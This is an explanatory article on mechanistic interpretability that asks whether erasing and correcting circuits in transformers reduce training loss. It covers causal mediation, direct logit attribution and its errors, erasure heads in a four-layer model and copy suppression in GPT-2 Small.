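# Indirect contributions to training loss and the question of loss-neutral circuits

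## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers usually explain a network one component at a time, asking what each contributes. A component is any part that they can remove or alter separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer, or a single weight. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

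Some components fit badly into this scheme because they appear to contribute nothing to the prediction. One cancels what an earlier component produced. Another changes the network's confidence but not its first choice. Training changes the weights only to lower the training objective, a single number that measures prediction error and sometimes includes a penalty for large weights, so it is puzzling that training builds and keeps parts that seem not to improve the predictions. Perhaps some parts of a trained network do nothing to reduce the error, or perhaps these parts reduce it by making other parts work better. Choosing between these explanations requires an exact definition of "reduces the loss", which requires some knowledge of how language models learn and compute.

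### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cross-entropy loss scores this forecast by the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The training loss is the average per-token loss over the training data. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a very small model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of log 4,096, or 8.32 nats per token. The trained model's loss was about 3.33 nats on its training text and 3.38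 on text it had not seen, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 29 for the right token.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes and every other weight stays put. A training step moves w a short way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of text, so the gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one. The gradient includes effects through every path in the network, so a weight in an early layer has a nonzero gradient whenever a slight change to it would alter the loss, even through a long chain of later components.

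Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w − η · λ · w

The constant λ sets the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent, this rule is the same as descending on L + (λ/2) · Σw², the training loss plus a penalty on squared weights. That sum is then the training objective. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight whose loss gradient stays at zero keeps about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps.

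### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Because every layer only adds, the stream after the last layer is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in this form:

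final stream = embedding + Σ over layers (attention output + MLP output)

The attention output is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns the current and earlier positions weights that sum to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by two matrices and adds the result to the stream. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

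The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

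Most transformers apply LayerNorm or a similar normalisation before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Analysts often leave it out of their formulas. Both Elhage's group and Barez and colleagues fold the scale and shift into the neighbouring matrices and treat the division as a mere rescaling. The division matters for indirect contributions because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so a component that adds a long vector shrinks every other component's share of what the next layer receives.

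A component's output can therefore affect the prediction by passing straight down the sum to the unembedding, or by changing the inputs to later components or to the normalisation steps.

### Superposition and the shortage of space

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that read from it and write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many neurons as the earlier ones.

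Networks seem to cope by superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the vector space. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a network that compresses a list of features x and then reconstructs it:

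x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In one case, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference is limited when features are rare, since overlapping features seldom occur together, and the ReLU with a negative bias b removes small false activations.

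Some interference always remains, and its size depends on the width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the fact that among many more than m unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more. In a stream of 512 dimensions, that is 0.044. The harm grows with the square of the overlap, so the loss from interference should be proportional to 1/m and halve when the width doubles. Their toy model behaves this way over a wide range of feature frequencies, and four families of open language models match the prediction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow toy models give some features vectors of almost zero length, even when all the features are alike. The number of features represented rises with width until all of them are represented.

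One can even put a price on the space. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines the capacity Cᵢ of feature i, roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself, and derives for a toy model

∂L/∂Cᵢ = −2nᵢ²/Cᵢ²

where nᵢ is the squared length of the feature's vector. The right-hand side is negative for every feature that has a vector. More room always lowers the loss, and among vectors of equal length it lowers the loss most for the feature with the least room.

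It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large models a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways, and the usual methods for extracting features can return interpretable ones even where there is no superposition. In support of superposition, *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose width is orders of magnitude smaller than that number. The comparison between the number of neurons and the number of dimensions holds either way, but it measures potential demand for space, not how much space a given model uses.

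### The claim and the objection

When space is short, some components might be useful only for upkeep. Elhage et al. (2021) reported "hints" that some neurons and heads do a kind of memory management, clearing dimensions that earlier layers have filled. Janiak, Rager and colleagues later identified heads in a four-layer transformer that erase an earlier head's output (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023). We will call a component a housekeeping component if its use lies in clearing, correcting or rescaling what other components write.

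The claim under test is that circuits of this sort manage the network's capacity and do not reduce the training loss. An eraser removes a vector from the residual stream and supplies no evidence about the next token, so a researcher who looked only for parts that make the right token more probable would miss it. If the claim is right, an account of a trained network needs a separate category for parts whose function is not prediction.

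The objection is that capacity is useful to a network only insofar as it improves predictions. Suppose a head clears a direction, and a later layer uses that direction for a feature that would otherwise have suffered interference. The loss is lower than it would have been without the head, so "managing capacity" describes how the circuit reduces the loss, and no circuit belongs in a separate category. Weight decay seems to strengthen the objection, since it should have shrunk away any component that didn't help reduce the loss.

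However, training does leave some useless things in place, at least at the scale of single connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes connections that exist only because features share directions, and that "make the loss worse, or at least don't help it". Turner and colleagues have since measured harmful ones in a trained transformer. We therefore can't conclude that a given housekeeping circuit helps just because training is powerful.

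### Four meanings of "reduces the loss"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself. Asked of a component, "does it reduce the loss?" can mean any of the following:

- Does the component's output lower the loss by going straight to the unembedding, while every later component keeps its original output?
- Does the loss rise when one removes the component and lets the rest of the network respond?
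- Does the loss fall when one scales the component's output up slightly from its trained strength?
- How much of the fall in loss over the whole of training came about through the component, including at stages when it did work that it no longer does?

Removing a component and scaling it slightly are different tests that are easily confused. Suppose the component's output is multiplied by a factor g, so that g = 1 gives the trained network and g = 0 gives the network without the component. Removal measures the difference in loss between g = 0 and g = 1, while slight scaling measures only the slope of the loss with respect to g at g = 1. That slope can be zero even when the loss is much higher at g = 0.

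A component's loss contribution is the loss without it minus the loss with it. If removing a head raises the loss from 3.38 to 3.40 nats, the head's contribution is +0.02, and it helps. A negative contribution means that the network predicts better without the component. Turner and colleagues use the same sign convention for what they call "helpfulness". A component is loss-neutral, in a given sense of contribution, when its contribution in that sense is zero.

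No experiment can establish that a component contributes exactly zero, so anyone who calls one neutral needs to set a tolerance for how small a contribution counts as neutral. Turner's group provides a reference point for its small model, which beats uniform guessing by 4.94 nats. The model has 331 million virtual weights (the effective connections that come from multiplying out the matrices between two endpoints), so the gain averages about 0.000000015 nats per virtual weight. An effect too small to notice in a whole attention head could be very large for a single virtual weight.

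Loss here means the average loss over the training distribution. Circuit research often measures something narrower. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers define a capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and they count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. A head may be indispensable on such a dataset yet make no measurable difference to the average loss, or it may hurt performance on the dataset but help on other text. Turner's group found that a single weight, too, typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Even for weights with a reliably positive average effect, the effect was negative in some batches of 16,384 tokens, and the group used about a billion tokens to estimate the averages for its random sample of weights.

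## Direct, indirect and total effects on the loss

The distinction between a component's direct effect and its effect through other components comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a cause among the paths by which it reaches an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gave the definitions that researchers now apply to neural networks. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin to treat them. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

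Write Y(x, z) for a patient's outcome under treatment x (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin intake z. Write Z(x) for the amount of aspirin that this patient would take under treatment x. Then:

total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

To measure the direct effect, we give the patient the drug but keep their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To measure the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

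Under these definitions, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing when the patient's aspirin intake is held at its untreated level. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

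Researchers can measure these quantities for a single input to a network, because they can run the network on that input as often as they like and set any internal value by hand. Medical researchers can't do this for a single patient, since nobody both takes and doesn't take the drug.

### The component as the cause

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models. The treatment was an edit to the prompt, such as changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and the outcome was the probability of "he" relative to "she". The mediators were neurons and attention heads. A head's indirect effect is the part of the edit's effect that passes through that head.

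To find out what a component contributes, one needs a different arrangement, in which the component itself is the cause and all the later components are the mediators. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define the three effects this way. They measure the effects on logits, but the definitions carry over to the loss. Let c be the component's output on some input and c̃ the substitute value that replaces it in an ablation. Let M(c) stand for the outputs of all later components when the component outputs c, and let L(c, M) be the loss. Then:

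total effect = L(c̃, M(c̃)) − L(c, M(c))

direct effect = L(c̃, M(c)) − L(c, M(c))

indirect effect = L(c, M(c̃)) − L(c, M(c))

The total effect, averaged over the data, is the component's loss contribution under removal. The direct and indirect effects follow the same sign convention. All three depend on the choice of c̃, which is zero here unless stated otherwise. A later section discusses this choice.

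The residual stream makes the three effects easy to compute, because it keeps every output as a separate term in a sum. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe the recipe:

- For the total effect, replace c with c̃ and let the rest of the network run.
- For the direct effect, run the network unaltered and, at the very end, subtract c from the stream and add c̃.
- For the indirect effect, replace c with c̃ so that the later components respond, then subtract c̃ at the very end and put c back.

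McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can have a direct effect only on the prediction at its own token position, because information moves between positions only through attention heads. A neuron that computes something at one token that the model uses ten tokens later has no direct effect on the later prediction, even if it improves that prediction a lot.

Papers use these terms differently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, defines a component's indirect effect as the change in the output after setting the component to another value and running the rest of the network. This is the total effect in the definitions above. The survey treats the input as the cause, so everything a component does counts as mediation.

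### Why the parts need not add up

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the network gives the right one a logit 4 higher than the wrong one. The loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.018 nats. One component supplies 2 of those 4 logits directly and the other 2 through a later component, so in logits its direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect of 4.

The direct and indirect effects on the loss don't add up to the total effect. Cutting the direct route reduces the lead from 4 logits to 2 and raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127, so the direct effect is 0.109. Cutting only the indirect route has the same result, so the indirect effect is also 0.109. Cutting both removes the lead and raises the loss to 0.693, so the total effect is 0.675, about three times the sum of the other two. Cross-entropy is almost flat where the network is confident and right, and it steepens as the lead shrinks,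 so removing the last 2 logits of the lead raises the loss far more than removing the first 2.

The remainder, 0.457 nats in this case, is the interaction:

interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a general expression for it. They treat the prompt as the cause, but the algebra is the same when a component takes that role. Let δ₁ be the change that an ablation makes to the final stream directly, and δ₂ the change that it makes through later components. Then

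interaction = δ₁ᵀ H̄ δ₂

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the stream, averaged over the region that the two changes span. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero or if the loss is a straight-line function over that region. Otherwise its possible size grows with both changes.

That explains why additivity sometimes seems to hold. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads came close to summing to the total, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. Their edit in that experiment only swapped "she" for "he", so it barely changed the network's internal values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested larger edits. They ranked heads by the damage from putting a head's altered output into a normal run, and again by the benefit from putting its normal output into an altered run. The two scores differ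 by exactly the interaction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in a single word. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium on a task that required naming the right one of two people, where the altered prompts used different names. Ablating a whole component is often a large change, so there is little reason to expect its effects to be additive.

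Interactions can also be negative. For example, in a network with squared-error loss and a perfect prediction, a component might shift the output by +1 and a later component might respond by shifting it by −1. Cutting either route leaves an error of 1, so the direct and indirect effects are both 1. Cutting both leaves no error, so the total effect is 0. A researcher could therefore conclude that the component is vital or useless, depending on which effect they measure.

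Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, provided the indirect effect is measured with the direct route already cut. In the two-token case this gives 0.109 + 0.566 = 0.675. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the statisticians Robins and Greenland originally named these quantities the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. The sum is exact because the indirect effect here includes the whole interaction. Cutting the indirect route first is equally valid and assigns the interaction to the direct effect instead. The fraction of a component's benefit that is indirect therefore has no unique value in general, although the total effect is the same under either convention.

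### A writer, an eraser and a reader

A component can have no direct effect on the loss and still matter a great deal, as a small example shows. An early component, the writer, adds a number x to one direction of the residual stream. Across inputs, x has mean 2 and variance 1. Later, an eraser detects x and adds −x to the same direction, which leaves it empty. A signal s then arrives in that direction, and a reader copies whatever the direction holds to the output. The network's task is to output s, whose average square is 9, and the loss is (output − s)². The output layer does not read the shared direction directly.

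| Components removed | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 |
| Eraser | s + x | 5 |
| Reader | 0 | 9 |
| Eraser and reader | 0 | 9 |

Without the eraser, the reader picks up x along with the signal. The error is then x, so the loss is the average of x², which is the squared mean plus the variance, 4 + 1 = 5. Without the reader, the output is zero, so the error is s and the loss is 9. If the eraser is removed too, the loss stays at 9, because no remaining component reads the direction that x is in.

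The eraser's direct effect is zero, because deleting −x from the final stream doesn't change the model's output if the reader's output stays at s. Its indirect and total effects are both 5, and all of that benefit comes from the reader's improved output.

The eraser's and reader's contributions depend on each other. The eraser lowers the loss by 5 when the reader is present and by nothing when it is absent. The reader lowers the loss by 9 when the eraser is present and by 9 − 5 = 4 when it is absent. The contributions measured by removing one component at a time sum to 5 + 9 = 14, but removing both raises the loss by only 9. The sum counts the same 5 units twice, because that part of the reduction requires both components.

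The direct effects are 0 for the writer, 0 for the eraser and 9 for the reader. They sum to the right total and correctly identify the component that delivers the signal, but they give the reader sole credit for a benefit that the components produce together. A benefit that passes through another component is always an interaction with that component, so a zero direct effect is no evidence that the eraser is loss-neutral. Dividing the shared 5 between the eraser and the reader needs an extra rule, such as the Shapley value, which a later section describes.

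Whether an erasing circuit lowers the loss depends on whether the circuit includes the writer. The eraser contributes 5 to the existing network, so it isn't neutral. The writer and eraser together contribute 0, because removing both leaves the loss at 0. Removing only the writer also leaves the loss at 0, since the eraser then has nothing to cancel. A defender of the claim that these circuits don't reduce the loss can therefore argue that the eraser only cancels something the network didn't need to write. That is correct in this example, but it would not be if a component between the two used x.

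### Interactions between components in trained models

The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of altering a set of components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Measuring components one at a time doesn't reveal any of these interaction terms. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 interaction terms for pairs of heads alone.

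Some of these effects are large. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small for the task of naming the right person. When Vaidyanathan's group replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on another prompt, the right name's logit advantage fell by 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by more, so once those were replaced, replacing the other 118 as well raised the advantage.

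Vig and colleagues compared the separate and joint effects of neurons, here meaning the entries of each layer's vector. In GPT-2 Small, changing the neurons one at a time raised the ratio of "he" to "she" by amounts that summed to 4.0 times its starting value. Changing them all at once raised it by 112.3 times that value. Part of this gap arises because effects that add in logits multiply in probability ratios. Many small increases summing to 4.0 would compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54, even if the neurons did not interact in logits. For attention heads on a different dataset, where the effects were far smaller, the separate and joint figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%.

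Holding some later components fixed while letting others respond gives a range of measurements between the direct effect and the total effect. In the example above, removing the writer leaves the loss unchanged if the eraser responds, but raises it by 5 if the eraser goes on writing −x. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method, which alters a set of components, pins a random selection of later ones at their original values, and averages over many such selections. On the naming task in GPT-2 Small, some heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when those are disabled. With every later component free to respond, the backups had an importance score of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. Pinning reversed the order, with the main heads scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

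### Direct logit attribution and its error

Researchers most often estimate direct effects by direct logit attribution. They multiply each component's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much it adds to each token's logit. The method needs no ablation and covers every component in a single run.

The obstacle is the last normalisation step, whose divisor σ depends on the whole stream. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by freezing σ at the value it had in the original run. McGrath and colleagues show that, with σ frozen and zero as the substitute value, the attribution equals the direct effect on the logits up to sign. If σ may change when the component disappears, the two come apart. Write σ′ for the standard deviation without the component, and R for the logit that the rest of the stream supplies in the original run. Then

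true direct effect = attributed effect + R · (1 − σ/σ′)

Here both effects are the logit with the component minus the logit without it. Suppose a component adds 0.1 to the correct token's logit, the rest of the stream supplies 10, and removing the component shrinks σ by 1%. The attribution is 0.1. But dividing by the smaller σ′ raises the remaining 10 to 10.10, so the logit hardly changes and the true direct effect is about zero. The attribution can therefore be almost entirely wrong when a component contributes little to the logit but noticeably to the stream's length.

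*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For the logit of the correct next token, it compared the attribution with the direct effect, measured by deleting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This is an average over heads and tokens, so the error in an individual attribution can be larger or smaller.

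To confirm the cause, Baroni's group replaced the division by σ with division by a constant, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model in between. The error in the resulting network was 0%. A control that was fine-tuned but kept its LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The change raised GPT-2 Small's loss by about 0.07 nats relative to the control. The experiment identifies the division by σ as the source of the error, but it doesn't make attributions in the original network more accurate.

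Because direct logit attribution freezes σ, it also leaves out effects on the loss that come from changes in σ. A change in σ rescales all the logits together, which alters the network's confidence but not the order of its predictions. Some neurons work mainly in this way, as a later section explains.

Even a perfect attribution would measure only the direct effect. It would give the eraser zero in the three-component example, but in a real transformer the output layer usually reads the shared direction to some extent. The writer would then get credit for x and the eraser an equal and opposite score, although the two cancel before the prediction. Janiak and colleagues warn that direct logit attribution can mislead in this way because it doesn't account for erasure.

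The gap between direct and total effects is wide in large models as well. McGrath and colleagues measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so those layers influenced the answer almost entirely through later ones. The last layers had only a direct effect, since little comes after them. In most layers the direct effect was larger than the total effect because later layers compensated for part of the damage. The researchers had expected the opposite. On these prompts, direct effects alone would have understated the importance of the early layers and overstated that of many later ones.

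### Successor heads

What a component appears to do can depend on the type of effect measured, as a 2023 experiment on a single attention head shows. Gould and colleagues studied successor heads, which turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ablated one in Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, on 128 randomly chosen passages of ordinary text. They kept the places where the ablation raised the loss, sorted them by what the head seemed to be doing there, and calculated each behaviour's share of the loss reduction. The table gives the shares when the ablation replaced the head's output with its output on other text.

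| Behaviour | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 33% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Acronyms | 11% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| A later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Copying an earlier token | 11% | 8% | 6.2% |

With the head's average output as the substitute, the shares for the next item in a sequence were 38.2%, 6.5% and 27%.

Each percentage is a share of its own column's loss reduction, and the three columns have different totals in nats. So 33% and 5.8% need not combine into 30%, and the table can't show which of the three effects is largest. Gould's group argue from these figures that the direct effect is the largest and that later components matter little to succession. The shares support a narrower claim, that when this head lowers the loss through later components, it mostly does so on other kinds of text. At least 72% of the indirect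 loss reduction fell outside all four behaviours, compared with at least 35% of the direct reduction. The experiment also left out the places where the head made predictions worse, so it doesn't measure the head's net contribution to the average loss by any route.

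## Erasing and correcting other components' output

The idea that some parts of a transformer clear space for others dates to 2021, when Elhage and colleagues suggested, in one sentence and a footnote, that certain neurons and attention heads read what a direction of the residual stream contains and write its negative back. Their evidence came from the weights.

A neuron has input weights, which determine the direction it reads, and output weights, which determine the direction it writes. The cosine similarity of the two is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions have a cosine near zero, but Elhage's group had seen neurons with very negative ones. Suppose a neuron reads the stream x along a unit vector w and writes −c times what it reads back along w. The stream's content in that direction goes from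 w·x to

(1 − c) · (w·x)

With c = 1 the direction is empty afterwards, and with c above 1 its content changes sign.

An attention head applies two matrices to what it reads, and their product is often called the OV matrix. If this matrix has a negative eigenvalue −λ, the head reverses some direction and scales it by λ. If the head puts a fraction a of its attention on the current token, it leaves 1 − aλ of that token's content in that direction, ignoring normalisation. The group had seen heads with large negative eigenvalues that attended mostly to the current token.

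They called these observations hints and said the neurons and heads might delete information only in some cases. That caveat matters because a component that removes the guess "again" only when the context rules it out is making a prediction rather than just deleting information.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of every MLP neuron in 12 newer open models. Each neuron in these models reads two directions, and the value read along one gates the value read along the other. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the main input weights and the output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. Strong cases of removal are rare, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 25% of neurons write along a direction they read (a cosine beyond ±0.5), and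 more than 80% of those are of a single type that reinforces it. By this threshold, less than 5% of all neurons could be removing what they read.

Even a strongly negative cosine isn't enough to determine what a neuron does. One neuron in OLMo-7B looks from its weights as if it erases "again", but when "again" is a plausible next word, the gate turns slightly negative and the neuron strengthens the word instead. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late neurons remove attributes the prediction doesn't need, but they left the ablations that would test this to later work.

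### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in a running network, GELU-4L. Neel Nanda had trained this four-layer transformer, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. They define erasure as a process in which a component writes a vector, other components use it, and a later component reads it and writes its negative.

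To track a vector b through the network, they computed its projection ratio with another vector a:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If *a* is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means all of *b* is present and 0 means none is. If *a* is the output of a later component, a ratio of −0.5 means the component removes half of *b*.

The group ran the model on 300 random samples of the training data and measured how long each component's output lasted. The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero). The projection ratio between the residual stream and L0H2's output rose to about 1 once the head had written, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 91% of its output. The middle half of the measurements ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads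 sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written. In an earlier write-up, the group attributed most of this spread to position in the text rather than to the text's content.

Most of the removal depends on the six heads reading what L0H2 wrote, not on their writing a fixed vector that happens to oppose it. Janiak's group tested this by subtracting L0H2's output from the information that the layer 2 heads move, leaving everything else in the network unchanged. The ratio after the layer 2 heads was then 0.91 instead of 0.12.

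The erasure distorts direct logit attribution. Janiak's group calculated how much each component added to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. L0H2's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. The correlation was only −0.16 when the group counted the erasing heads' whole output, probably because these heads also have many unrelated functions.

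Next, the group built four prompts on which attribution would mislead. They picked tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output, and wrote a context for each in which the model ranks that token first:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
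| A Python class definition, up to the name of its first method | __ | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 had a sizeable share of the attribution for each answer. But when the researchers fed it unrelated text and kept the prompt for the rest of the model, its score hardly changed. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the sentence is about, so it can't be working out the answer. The same swap strongly changed the scores of the four other heads with the highest attributions.

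Janiak's group didn't measure how the erasure affects the loss. Their earlier write-up lists a fourth step, in which the network benefits from the cleared direction because later components write something new there or because the unembedding reads it. It leaves that step to future work. L0H2 resembles heads that carry information about position, but its function is also uncertain. It would be surprising if six heads cancelled one head this consistently for no benefit, but the benefit is an inference.

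### What leftover output costs

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured how leaving the token embedding in GPT-2 Small's residual stream affects the loss. They subtracted the embedding just after the first MLP had read it and added its own output. The average loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. A component that erased the embedding at that point would therefore have reduced the loss slightly, but training had not produced one that erased it completely.

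This doesn't show that the benefit came from freed capacity. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a leftover embedding tends to raise the logit for repeating the current token. Removing it may have helped the output directly, without any later component using the freed space.

In other networks, leftovers seem to do no harm. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a similar intervention on two-layer transformers that sort lists. The experimenters deleted the first attention layer's output right after the first MLP used it, then checked whether the top prediction at every position stayed the same. If it did, the leftover output was redundant. Predictions changed in some of the trained networks, including two in which the second attention layer still used other parts of the residual stream. A component that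 erased the output in those networks would have removed something useful. The test compares only top predictions, so it would miss a small change in loss.

Cancellation also occurs on a far larger scale in big language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that one or two early layers write enormous values into a few entries of the stream, where they dominate until one or a few late layers write values of the same size and opposite sign. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing these values from LLaMA3 8B, by deleting the first MLP's output at the opening token, made attention sinks disappear, meaning that heads no longer concentrated their attention on that token. The network therefore uses the large values before it cancels them. If attention sinks lower the loss, the writer and eraser together lower it too, unlike the pair in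 the earlier worked example, which had no combined effect.

Theoretical work supports the idea that erasure can be indispensable. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Values left over from one pass can interfere with the next, so its constructions reset them to zero. These networks are built by hand, so the result doesn't show how often trained networks face the same problem.

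Several recent designs change the residual stream itself. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, a later layer can't pick out an early layer's output from everything else in the running sum. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) starts from a related difficulty: in an ordinary transformer, a layer that wants to revise a stored value must work out what the value is and write the difference. The proposed design builds this correction into each update. In its simplest form, with a unit vector k for the direction, a target value v and a strength β, the content along k becomes

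(1 − β) · old value + β · v

With β = 1 the update overwrites the old value, and with v = 0 as well it is a pure erasure.

Such designs can lower the loss. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design in which each layer selects from the separate changes that earlier layers made, instead of from accumulated sums. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, this improved on the standard design by 8.2%. If that figure refers to perplexity, the exponential of the loss, it corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.09 nats. The result suggests that plain accumulation raises the loss, but the design also gives layers new routes to earlier information, so we can't attribute the whole gain to less crowding.

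### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of one component correcting others is a head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, that lowers the probability of words already in the text. McDougall's group call this copy suppression. It has three steps:

- Earlier components predict that a word from the context will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
- L10H7 attends back to the place where "love" occurred.
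- It writes to the residual stream in a direction that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in both of the head's main circuits. One determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. The other determines where the head attends. When the group supplied a token's unembedding vector as the current prediction, the head attended most to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

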